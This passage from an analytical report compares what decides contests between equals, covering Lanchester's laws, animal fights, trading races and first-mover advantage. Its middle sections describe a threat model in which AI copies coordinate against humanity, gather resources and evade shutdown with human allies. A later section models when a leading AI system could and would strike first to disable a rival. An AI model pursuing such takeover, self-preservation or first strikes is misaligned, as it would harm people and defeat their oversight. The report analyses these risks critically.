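Under the square law, only the side that starts with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers can have survivors, because the constant cannot change sign. If 1,000 units fight 700 equally good ones to the finish, the constant is 1,000² − 700² = 510,000. The larger side destroys all 700 and keeps √510,000, or about 714 units, so it loses about 286.

Lanchester thought that hand-to-hand fighting before firearms worked differently. Only the men at the front can fight, each against one opponent, and the larger side's extra men wait behind them for a turn. If the fighters are equally good, both sides lose men at the same rate. Artillery firing blindly into an area produces the same pattern for another reason. The shells hit more when more guns are firing, but also when more targets are standing in the area, so both numbers appear in each equation:

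dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing now gives dA/dB = b/a, and integrating gives the linear law, aA − bB = constant. The same 1,000 units lose 700 in destroying the opposing 700, so 300 survive.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors when 1,000 fight 700 | 714 | 300 |
| Survivors if the 1,000 arrive as two groups of 500, one after the other | 100 | 300 |
| Survivors if the 1,000 then have to fight another 700 | 141 | none |
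| Quality needed to make up for having half the numbers | 4 times | 2 times |
| Quality needed to make up for having a third of the numbers | 9 times | 3 times |

When the units are equally good, the larger side wins under either law if both fight to the end, but the laws differ in how many units the winner loses. Under the square law, a force of 1,000 can destroy two armies of 700 in succession, while under the linear law it has too few left to beat the second. Under the square law, splitting a force into equal groups that fight one after the other also divides its fighting strength by the number of groups.

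Under Tullock's formula, as applied to armies above, an army with half its opponent's resources can match it by having twice the skill. The linear law gives the same result. Under the square law, twice the skill makes up for only about 30% fewer units.

The laws also have different implications for how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose a side spends a budget M on N units, each of quality M/N. Under the square law, its fighting strength is (M/N) × N² = MN, so buying more units of lower quality always makes it stronger. Under the linear law, its strength is (M/N) × N = M, so the number of units makes no difference.

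A side with few but good units should therefore avoid an open free-for-all. MacKay suggests hiding guns or tanks well apart, perhaps just inside the edge of a wood, so that the enemy has to fire blind and its numbers count for less. The dispersal and concealment of the modern system that Biddle describes should have a similar effect.

### Tests on real battles

Older battle records usually give only each army's strength at the start and the end. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) point out in *Putting the art before the force* that a single battle recorded this way fits the square law and the linear law equally well, because the analyst can choose whatever effectiveness matches the totals. A proper test of which law fits better needs daily figures.

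Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, tested the square law against the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. The battle suited the test because the 21,500 Japanese defenders got no reinforcements and fought almost to the last man. The Americans landed 54,000 troops on the first day and 19,000 more within a week, and they counted their casualties daily. Engel judged the fit by eye and found that the law reproduced the number of American troops still in action.

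*Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the exercise with billions of simulated battles and a proper measure of fit, R², which equals 1 for a perfect match. The square law scored 0.994, but the linear law scored 0.903 and the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, scored 0.941. A wide range of other equations scored above 0.99. Nobody had recorded Japanese losses day by day, so each equation could be fitted using whatever Japanese curve worked best.

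The choice of law also changes how effective each side's soldiers appear to have been. One Japanese defender was about five times as effective as one American attacker in the square law's best fit, but only equally effective in the linear law's. The Americans had 3.4 times as many men. Under the square law, that advantage is squared to about 11.5, so they would win comfortably even against soldiers five times as effective.

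The square law fits other battles less well. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) tested it on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. Modeling the campaign as a single square-law battle did not match the data. Modeling it as three successive battles, with new coefficients every six or seven days, did match, but so did assuming that casualties were constant within each period. Hartley and Helmbold considered the law neither proved nor disproved.

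The German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 left daily records for both sides. Jerome Bracken analyzed ten days of these records and favoured the linear law. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits. Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) added the 1943 battle of Kursk and found that none of the three laws fitted either battle particularly well or did consistently better than the others. Thomas Lucas and John Dinges got better results for Kursk by counting only the troops actually in combat, and the linear law then fitted best.

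| Data | Square law R² | Linear law R² | Logarithmic law R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troops in action | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons combined | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, soldiers and weapons combined | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only troops in combat | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |

The Iwo Jima scores exaggerate how well Lanchester's equations fit, because they compare running totals of troops, which almost any smoothly falling curve comes close to matching. Daily losses are much harder to match. When Lucas and Dinges split Kursk into four phases, such as attack against prepared defences and withdrawal, R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws, but also for a model that used only the average losses in each phase. Knowing the type of fighting improved the fit a lot, and Lanchester's equations added almost nothing further.

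None of the basic Lanchester laws fits consistently. The Dupuy Institute, which built the Kursk database, says the equations failed when tested on the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes.

Pincombe and colleagues found part of the reason in the same Kursk data. On days when the Soviets had more troops relative to the Germans, they also took heavier relative losses (a correlation of 0.70), which is the reverse of what the square law implies. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more men where they expect heavier losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole pattern. From the fourth day onward, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in the battle. But that weight multiplied by the number of Soviet troops correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). This fits Lanchester's model of unaimed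 fire, provided that fire is measured by ammunition used rather than by the number of soldiers.

Large battles also tend to consist of many small fights, and the bigger army may not outnumber its opponent in each of them. This could explain why broader comparisons favour numbers even less. Hartley and Kruse (1989), in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, pooled one set of 92 land battles, another of 83, and the Battle of Britain, and found that the best-fitting law lies somewhere between the linear and the logarithmic. A later estimate by Hartley, which MacKay reports, implies that fighting strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7. At that exponent, units 1.6 times as good would make up for having half as many, and a fixed budget would be better spent on fewer, better units, which reverses the earlier advice. But the best-fitting exponent varies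 so much from battle to battle that an average is little help in predicting any particular one.

These tests measure only how quickly armies lose men, not which army wins. They are evidence against calculating a side's strength by squaring its number of soldiers, but they do not show that an army of 1,000 has no advantage over an equally good army of 700.

### Ants, mongooses and monkeys

Contests between animals can be studied in conditions closer to an experiment. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested the prediction that open ground favours numbers and broken ground favours strong individuals. They first used the strategy game *Age of Empires II* to set a small army of strong soldiers (Teutonic Knights) against growing numbers of weaker ones (Two-Handed Swordsmen). On a featureless map, the Knights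 could beat up to 50 Swordsmen. On a map where water barriers funnelled the Swordsmen into narrow gaps, nine Knights could beat up to 70.

The change is in the direction Lanchester's laws imply, but it is modest. If the open map had followed the square law exactly and the other map the linear law, the limit would have risen from 50 to nearly 280. Swordsmen fight at arm's length, so even on open ground only a few can reach one Knight at a time.

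Lymbery and colleagues then used live ants. Australian meat ants are large and always beat the tiny Argentine ant one on one. The researchers put 20 meat ants in each plastic arena with up to 200 Argentine ants. Half the arenas were bare, and the others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. The strips limited how many ants could reach one opponent at once, without giving either side a better position as high ground would. Fewer meat ants died in the arenas with strips, but the experiment doesn't show that the strips changed who won. In the wild, Argentine ants live in colonies far larger than 200 and do best on disturbed land, where people have cleared away the undergrowth and debris.

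An ant colony with fixed resources can also raise more workers if it puts less into each one's armour. A study of X-ray scans from more than 500 species, described in Darwin College's *The ants go marching two by two*, found that species with thinner outer shells formed larger colonies. The study doesn't show that the larger colonies win more fights, since extra workers also forage and dig.

Mongoose fights fit this report's question better because both sides belong to the same species. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) used 19 years of records on wild banded mongooses in Uganda. Groups of about 20 adults line up against their neighbours, then bite, scratch and wrestle, sometimes to the death. In 90 fights with a known winner and full data on both groups, the best predictors of victory were the number of adult males, which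 had the larger effect, and the age of the oldest male.

The number of males predicted the winner better than total group size did, probably because females rarely join the physical fighting. Similarly, the number of soldiers present at Kursk was a poor guide to the amount of shooting. The oldest males were seldom the heaviest, so Green and colleagues attribute their value to experience, which counts as capability here. The benefit faded with age, and males over about 11 years old seemed to make their group more likely to lose. These findings are observational, so some other advantage, such as a richer territory, could explain both the extra males and the victories.

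Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, reviewed 33 studies of fights between groups of wild animals, including wolves, lions, hyenas and several kinds of monkey. Larger groups won more often in 25 of them. Seven found no effect, and one, on vervet monkeys, found that smaller groups won more often. Each study counts once, however many fights it covered, so the tally shows how common the advantage is but not how large.

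Gareta García and colleagues found that larger groups of vervet monkeys in a South African reserve spread out more. The smallest group usually covered 20 to 50 metres, while the largest most often covered more than 100. When two groups met, the more tightly packed one had better odds of winning.

Their mathematical model gives a possible reason. A fruit tree feeds only so many monkeys, so a group above that size has to split up among several trees. When rivals arrive, the members in distant trees have to stop eating and travel to the fight, and if the group wins, they must share the fruit with everyone else in it. Suppose a group of 40 wants a tree that feeds 20. If it wins, each member can expect half a meal. If only 40% of them come to fight, 16 monkeys face a full rival group of 20, so the larger group is outnumbered.

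This depends on the winners sharing equally. If the monkeys that fought could keep the food, more would join and the larger group would regain much of its advantage. The data are also limited to four groups from one population, and the smallest group may be unusual in other ways. Still, the model shows that a large side benefits from its size only if its members can reach the fight and have a reason to join it.

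### Karnofsky's argument from copies

In the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity just because they are easy to copy, even if no single system were smarter than a person. Running another copy only takes a computer, while a government that wants more soldiers has to recruit and train people. Karnofsky's AIs can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Earlier arguments of this kind, such as Nick Bostrom's, mostly relied on a system far more intelligent than anyone alive.

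The estimate starts from the fact that training a system takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI already has the hardware, and can use it to run copies once training ends. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times Google's staff, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money as programmers, scientists or traders and rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the machines they had. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions.

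Both inputs are adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain to estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need. Karnofsky sets the date at around 2036. He assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run is ten times larger than her central estimate of what would be available by then. Using both central estimates cuts the result a hundredfold, to about 3 million copies. Karnofsky replies that under those estimates human-level AI would arrive later, after a larger training run, and so with more copies. But the number of copies depends on the ratio of training computation to the computation needed to run each copy, so anything that reduces the first without reducing the second shrinks the population.

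The argument is about AIs competing with people, and it implies less for a contest between two companies or states with equally good AI systems. Each side's number of copies depends on its computing power, so having twice the copies amounts to having twice the resources. Whether that lead gives more than a twofold advantage depends on whether the contest resembles aimed fire. Looking for a valuable flaw in a piece of software is more like a raffle. If only the first finder gains and every copy is equally likely to be first, the side with twice the copies has a two-thirds chance of winning, as in Tullock's formula with r = 1. Overwhelming one defended computer system with attacks from many directions might be closer to the square law, but nobody has measured this.

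### Limits on what copies can do

Computing power is the obvious limit on the number of copies. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Karnofsky's scenario therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper by 2036, or on training using much less of it, in which case fewer copies would fit on the hardware used for training. An owner may also have better uses for the machines than running every copy that would fit, such as serving customers or training the next model.

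Physical work is a second bottleneck. Extra copies can speed up drug design, but patients in a trial still take months to respond, and factories take years to build. If a project needs 12 months of thinking and 12 months of physical testing, a million copies working in perfect parallel still can't finish it in less than a year. A rival with a tenth as many copies might need a few days longer. Karnofsky expects AIs to get around their lack of bodies by hiring or persuading people and by operating robots remotely, but that wouldn't make the tests any faster.

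People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AIs but expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe, for instance by getting human allies to rent property and machines for them. Finding such a refuge is more plausible for millions of copies already working throughout the economy than for a few in one guarded data centre.

The most serious doubt is whether the copies would be on the same side. Karnofsky assumes they would coordinate against people, because his question is only what would happen if they did. In practice the copies would have different employers, some of them rival governments. Copies of the same software can have opposing goals, as when Flick and colleagues had Stockfish play itself and each copy tried to win for its own colour. Similarly, if an AI works for whoever gives it instructions, one copy could be defending a bank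 while another tries to break into it.

### Why copies might coordinate well and fail together

Copies that do share a goal have advantages no human organization can match. A copy can predict what another will do by considering what it would do with the same information. If one copy learns something useful, its owner can share its notes with all the others, or replace them with the retrained model, within hours, whereas every new human employee has to learn the job separately. Copies also need not have careers, families or salaries to protect, so the usual reasons for shirking are weaker.

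Vervets hang back because each monkey has to feed itself. Worker ants have much less reason to, since most cannot reproduce and their genes survive only if the colony does. Copies working towards one shared outcome would be more like the ants, but even identical copies would be more like the monkeys if each were trained to maximize its own score.

Some coordination problems remain whatever the copies' motives. Copies working on the same problem have to divide it up, read each other's results and avoid undoing each other's changes. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 copies have 45 possible conversations and 1,000 have 499,500. A hierarchy avoids most of these conversations, but the copies at the top then have to summarize the work of many others and can lose important details. Experiments that add more AI agents to a task, discussed later with competition between similar AI agents,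 give some idea of how serious these problems are.

The similarity that makes copies predictable to each other also makes their mistakes alike. Suppose a reviewer misses a particular kind of security flaw 20% of the time. Three reviewers who err independently will all miss it 0.8% of the time. If the three are copies with the same blind spot, they may all miss it in the same 20% of cases, in which case adding the second and third does not lower the miss rate.

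Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the answers of n copies reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ is 0.5, ten copies are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two. When ρ is 0.1, a thousand are equivalent to about ten. Giving copies different instructions or information lowers the correlation, but it may not remove a blind spot they all acquired in training. The problem affects judgement more than labour, since a thousand copies can still search a thousand different files.

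The similarity between copies also makes them vulnerable. A forged message that deceives one copy will probably deceive many of the others, so an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. An owner can reduce that risk by running several different models, but they will be worse at predicting each other.

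## The view that speed and moving first decide

A side can run its copies of an AI model faster instead of running more of them. Ten copies and one copy running ten times as fast do the same amount of thinking in a day, but the fast copy has an edge on problems where each step depends on the last. It finishes ten steps in the time an ordinary copy takes to finish one, and extra copies don't help because none of them can start a step before the previous step is done.

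Thinking faster, reacting faster and arriving first are different advantages, though they are easily confused. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has to react within a fraction of a second, so skill at long calculation doesn't help. A slow walker who sets out early enough can reach a summit before a runner who starts later. These advantages can differ greatly in value even within one game. In the chess results described earlier, extra thinking time was worth far more than moving first.

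### Reacting faster

The best-known military argument for fast reactions comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of war. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a collection of his briefings, describes each side as repeating four steps, known as the OODA loop: observe the situation, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. A side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change.

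Suppose A needs four minutes to complete a loop and B needs six. B observes at the start and acts at minute 6, but A changes the situation at minute 4. B observes again at minute 6 and acts at minute 12, but A acts again at minute 8. Both of B's actions are therefore based on outdated observations. A acts three times in those 12 minutes, and only its action at minute 8 is based on an outdated observation, because B acted at minute 6.

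If both kept up this pace, A would always have made 1.5 times as many moves as B. If moves count as effort, Tullock's formula with r = 1 gives A a 60% chance of winning. According to a footnote in the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, quoted in the essay *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, the faster side's advantage increases with every cycle. For that to happen, B has to slow down or make worse decisions as it falls behind. Boyd expected this, because an opponent who cannot make sense of events becomes confused.

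Slightly East of New (2017), a website about Boyd's ideas, summarizes his briefings and lists the cases that inspired him. They are the American F-86 fighter against the MiG-15 in Korea, a 1974 competition between two American prototypes, Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976, and Germany's defeat of France in 1940. Except in the prototype competition, the two sides were hardly equal. Many American pilots in Korea were better trained than their opponents, and Germany also had the better plan in 1940. Boyd chose the cases because the quicker side won, so they illustrate his theory but don't test it.

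Later air combat gives this view mixed support. Stillion's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* analyzed more than 1,450 aerial victories since 1965 and concluded that extreme speed and manoeuvrability may be losing their value as sensors and missiles improve. Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft* describes Stillion's ideal future fighter as a large, slow aircraft that carries smaller ones. This weakens the case for fast aircraft more than the case for fast decision loops, since a long-range sensor lets its owner observe sooner. A list of victories also omits encounters in which an aircraft used its speed to escape.

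Boyd's admirers object to the slogan that the faster loop wins. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) collects passages from a book by the scholar Frans Osinga. Osinga accepts that Boyd often recommended speed but thinks the slogan misses much of his theory. Boyd's associate Chuck Spinney makes a similar point in *Speed versus Quickness*. Orientation matters most, because a side with faster loops can still lose the initiative if it misreads what it sees.

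This makes the theory more plausible but less relevant to equal contests. Working out what is going on is part of capability, so it gives neither of two equally capable sides an advantage. That leaves the slogan's cruder claim about raw speed, which has practical consequences because the loop underpins the Pentagon's plans for linking commanders and sensors across all its forces (Price 2023, *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*).

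### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Financial markets offer a cleaner test because in some trades, such as latency arbitrage, everyone already knows the right move. Suppose a share trades at £10.00 on two exchanges, and its price on one jumps to £10.05. For a moment, somebody on the other exchange is still offering to sell at £10.01. The first trader to accept that offer makes 4p a share, unless the seller cancels it first.

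Ordinary market data records only the winners of such races, because failed attempts to buy or cancel do not appear in the list of orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the full message traffic between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the replies sent to traders who were too late. The data covered all the shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in total.

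They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- Either some tried to trade while others tried to cancel, or at least two tried to trade.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

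For the last condition, they added the exchange's processing time for the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction they observed from any trader. Any message that arrived within that interval had to be a response to the same outside news. They capped the interval at 500 microseconds, because after a longer delay the second sender might have seen other news.

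The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres, and the median was 46 microseconds. Races in a typical share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet about 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares took place during races.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They also had 87% of the losses, because they entered so many races and mostly competed against each other. The most successful firm was the first to succeed in 21% of races and the first to fail in another 18%. The second most successful firm was the first to succeed in 18% and the first to fail in 27%. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first did not win, because random delays inside the exchange's computers let a later one overtake it.

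A firm without the best equipment had almost no chance, so the contest between fast and slow firms was close to an all-pay auction. Among the fastest firms, luck partly determined who won a particular race, but each firm had to keep spending on speed to stay in that group.

The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winning trade was losing money a second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add up to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined.

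Slower traders and investors pay for this. The six leading firms did about 80% of the taking in races, and other participants had posted 58% of the offers they took. Because a faster firm may pick off any offer, traders who post offers give everybody a slightly worse price to cover the risk. This costs about £42 per £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, measured by the gap between the prices they pay and the prevailing market price.

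### Rules that make speed worthless

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchanges. Modern exchanges accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time in order of arrival. Even if every firm had the same equipment and saw the news at the same moment, one message would still be processed first. If one of five equally fast firms has an outdated offer on the exchange, its cancellation has only a one-in-five chance of arriving before the others' orders to buy.

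When trading firms buy faster equipment, news still makes prices outdated, and one firm still gets to trade on them first. According to the slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, these arbitrage opportunities look like a constant of the market despite the arms race. A firm gains by being faster than its rivals, but if they all become twice as fast, they have all paid for equipment without changing their relative speeds.

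Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and process them together at a single price. A trader with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit only when the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which would happen one time in 10,000. If several traders wanted the same outdated offer, it would go to whoever bid the most. In the earlier example, they would bid the price up from £10.01 towards £10.05, so most of the profit would go to the seller.

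The traders, their equipment and the gap in speed are the same under both systems, but in one the gap decides the race and in the other it decides almost nothing. A batch auction would not help a trader who needs ten minutes to understand an announcement that others understand at once. It removes only the reward for tiny differences in reaction time, at the cost of making everyone wait up to a tenth of a second. The fastest firms also make billions from the present design and have good reason to defend it. (Response speed matters among AI shopping agents too, as the discussion of competition between similar agents shows.)

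### Fast thinkers and slow steps

Slow steps such as physical tests limit a fast thinker just as they limit a large number of copies. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a decision cycle and becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a task spent thinking, so the remaining time limits the overall speedup. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a software team spends nine days writing a new version and one day waiting for test results. If the team thinks ten times faster, the writing takes 0.9 days but the wait still takes one, so the cycle drops from 10 days to 1.9, which is 5.3 times faster. With the same speedup in thinking, a drug company that spends one month designing a trial and nine months running it would go from 10 months to 9.1, which is only 1.1 times faster.

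| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Shortening the slow steps also becomes more valuable as thinking speeds up. In the software team's new 1.9-day cycle, waiting for tests takes more than half the time. Doubling the speed of thought again would cut the cycle to 1.45 days, but a rival that halved its waiting time instead would get down to 1.4 days.

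The calculation holds the number of slow steps fixed, but a fast thinker may be able to avoid some of them. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with one day of thought and nine days of testing. If the team thinks ten times faster and saves the time, the project falls from 100 days to 91. If the team instead uses the full day to do ten days' worth of thinking, and this improves its planning enough that it needs only five rounds, the project takes 50 days.

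Even a small time saving can matter a great deal if only the first to finish gets anything. Suppose two drug companies are racing for the same patent, and one designs trials ten times faster, so it starts testing 0.9 months earlier. If both trials took exactly nine months, the faster designer would always win. If their lengths vary independently around nine months with a standard deviation of two months, it wins about 62% of the time. The traders in London had the same problem on a much smaller scale. They couldn't make the exchange process messages any faster, but the exchange delayed all of them, so the quickest could still come first.

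### Arriving first in a market

Being early to a market is a different matter from being quick in it. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, list four ways in which the first firm to sell a product can gain a lasting advantage:

- It can stay ahead in technology, through patents, secrecy or practice.
- It can take scarce assets before anyone else, such as good sites, raw materials or a place in customers' minds.
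- Its customers may find it costly to switch, for instance because they have trained their staff on its product.
- Its product may become more useful as more people use it, so that the largest network attracts the next customer.

Followers have advantages too. They can wait to see which design customers like, sell into a market that the pioneer paid to create, and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Lieberman and Montgomery cite 1981 research that found imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. The pioneer may also be slow to replace a product that still sells well. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered minicomputers and then collapsed when personal computers displaced them.

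For a long time, surveys seemed to show that pioneers did better than later entrants. In PIMS, a large database of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half of them led their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that such databases include only firms that are still in business, so they leave out the pioneers that failed. The firms also classified themselves, and 52% of those in PIMS called themselves pioneers. After a few decades, employees of a successful company may sincerely believe that it was first in its market even if it wasn't.

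Golder and Tellis used books and articles written as each product was emerging to identify the first firm to sell in each of 36 categories. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it had stopped selling the product under its original brand.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders | Pioneers in surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% | rarely counted |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% | about 30% |
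| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% | almost half |

Counting only the pioneers that survived raises their average share from 10% to 19%, so survivor bias explains about half the gap between Golder and Tellis's figure and the one from the surveys. They attribute most of the rest to firms wrongly identified as pioneers. Miller Lite, which an earlier study treated as the first light beer, appeared 14 years after Trommer's Red Letter. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers.

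The table's "early leaders" are the firms that had the largest share when sales began to grow quickly. They entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, and Golder and Tellis suggest that waiting and then investing heavily may be the better strategy. But these firms had already beaten their early rivals, which is why they are in the group, so it is not surprising that few of them failed. The comparison leaves out the firms that waited and then lost. A fair test of waiting would compare pioneers with every follower.

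Which firm counts as the first mover also depends on how researchers define the market. Golder and Tellis treat 3M as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox as a later entrant, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copiers, a separate market. Golder and Tellis reasonably answer this kind of objection by arguing that if researchers may define markets as narrowly as they like, any successful firm can be the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against first-mover advantage.

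Even a correct failure rate wouldn't show how moving first affects a firm that is otherwise equal to its rivals, because many pioneers lost to companies with more money or a better product. In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) separated late entrants that innovated from those that did not. The innovators could outgrow the pioneer and slow its growth, but the others had smaller potential markets and fewer repeat customers than the pioneer. According to *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, pioneers do worse in categories where later technology is much better and quality matters most to customers.

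The pioneer has the advantage over a late entrant with nothing new to offer, which is the closest of these cases to an equal contest. Lieberman and Montgomery cite two studies that suggest the same. Money-market funds are easy to imitate, yet the first fund of its kind held 29% of its market on average, compared with 19% for the second and 6% for the third. In Trondheim, Norway, the earliest discount grocers kept an advantage over later chains even though the shops were essentially similar.

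A larger market share does not always mean more profit. In the PIMS data, pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. The average time before a new product faced a competitor also fell, from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in 1967–86. In studies that include price and advertising, these generally affect results more than order of entry does.

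### Striking first

A firm that enters a market first cannot usually destroy the next one to arrive. An AI system that reached a dangerous level of capability first might be able to, and a simple model describes when it would succeed. The leader starts preparing an attack as soon as it is able to. The laggard reaches the same level later and starts preparing a defence. An attack that lands before the defence is ready disables the laggard permanently, and one that lands afterwards does nothing. The leader's attack therefore works if

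attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 7. If the second system lags the first by two days, its defence is ready on day 9 and both systems survive. If the lag is five days, its defence would be ready on day 12, two days too late. The second system can also attack, but against a leader that is preparing a defence it succeeds only if lag + attack time < defence time, and a leader that attacks at once will always strike first.

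If attacking takes less time than defending, the leader can win however small its lead. Computer security may work like this when both sides have put in little effort. If a program has 100 hidden flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. The defender gains the advantage once it has found nearly all the flaws. If it has fixed 99, an attacker that finds ten of the 100 at random has only a 10% chance of finding the one that remains.

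Steps that faster thinking cannot shorten also affect this balance. For example, an attack might take nine days of thought and one of other work, while the defence takes one day of thought and eight of getting everyone to install an update. A defender who is half a day behind is then ready on day 9.5, before the attack is ready on day 10. If both sides think ten times faster, the attack takes 1.9 days and the defence 8.1, so the defender is almost a week too late. If the attacker had to build or move equipment while the defender only had to think, the same speed-up would favour the defender.

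Being able to win doesn't make an attack worthwhile. If p is the chance of success, attacking pays when

p > (value of peace − value of a failed attack) / (value of victory − value of a failed attack)

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 60, and a failed attack −40 because the victim would retaliate or stop trading. The leader should then attack only if its chance of success is above 71%. If a failed attack did the leader so little harm that it was worth 50, any chance above 20% would be enough. If the leader instead feared that the laggard would threaten it later, and so valued peace at only 30, the original threshold would fall from 71% to 50%.

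Doubt about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. A system that would succeed 90% of the time if ahead and 10% if behind has a 50% chance when either position is equally likely. Having more rivals has a similar effect. An attacker with an independent 90% chance against each of four opponents has a 66% chance of defeating all four, and less if it has to divide its effort among them. Both figures are below the original threshold.

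The weakest assumption is that a successful attack leaves the victim unable to respond. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate even if a surprise attack destroys their bases at home. If an AI system could similarly keep allies or copies of itself out of reach, then even a successful first strike could leave the attacker worse off than peace would, however early it struck.

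## The view that persistence decides

On this view, a contest between equals goes to the side that is able and willing to bear the losses and effort for longer. A side that survives the opening attack can sometimes win just by continuing to fight. Its opponent may have more soldiers, more copies and faster decisions, and still withdraw because the losses and effort have come to outweigh the value of winning.

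### Two animals waiting

*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) analyses the simplest case, in which two equal animals display at each other without fighting. Displaying uses up both animals' time and energy, and the one that stays longer gets the prize. Biologists call this the war of attrition.

In an interview with Web of Stories, Maynard Smith explained the game with a $10 prize. Suppose waiting costs each player $1 a minute. The contest ends when one leaves, so both pay for the same number of minutes, even if the winner was prepared to stay much longer.

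No fixed waiting time is stable in a population of such players. If everyone leaves after three minutes, and chance decides who leaves a moment earlier, each player expects $2, which is half of the $10 prize minus $3 for waiting. A newcomer who stays a few seconds longer always wins and makes about $7. If everyone leaves after six minutes instead, each player expects to lose $1, so a newcomer who leaves at once and gets nothing does better.

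What can last is a random waiting time. Staying another six seconds costs 10 cents. If the opponent has a 1% chance of leaving in those six seconds, staying also gains 1% of $10, which is 10 cents. A player facing such an opponent does equally well by leaving now, in a minute or in an hour, so no other plan can beat random waiting. Maynard Smith showed that this strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once a whole population uses it, no rare alternative can spread. If v is the value of the prize and x is the cost a player is prepared to pay, x follows the distribution

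p(x) = (1/v) e^(−x/v)

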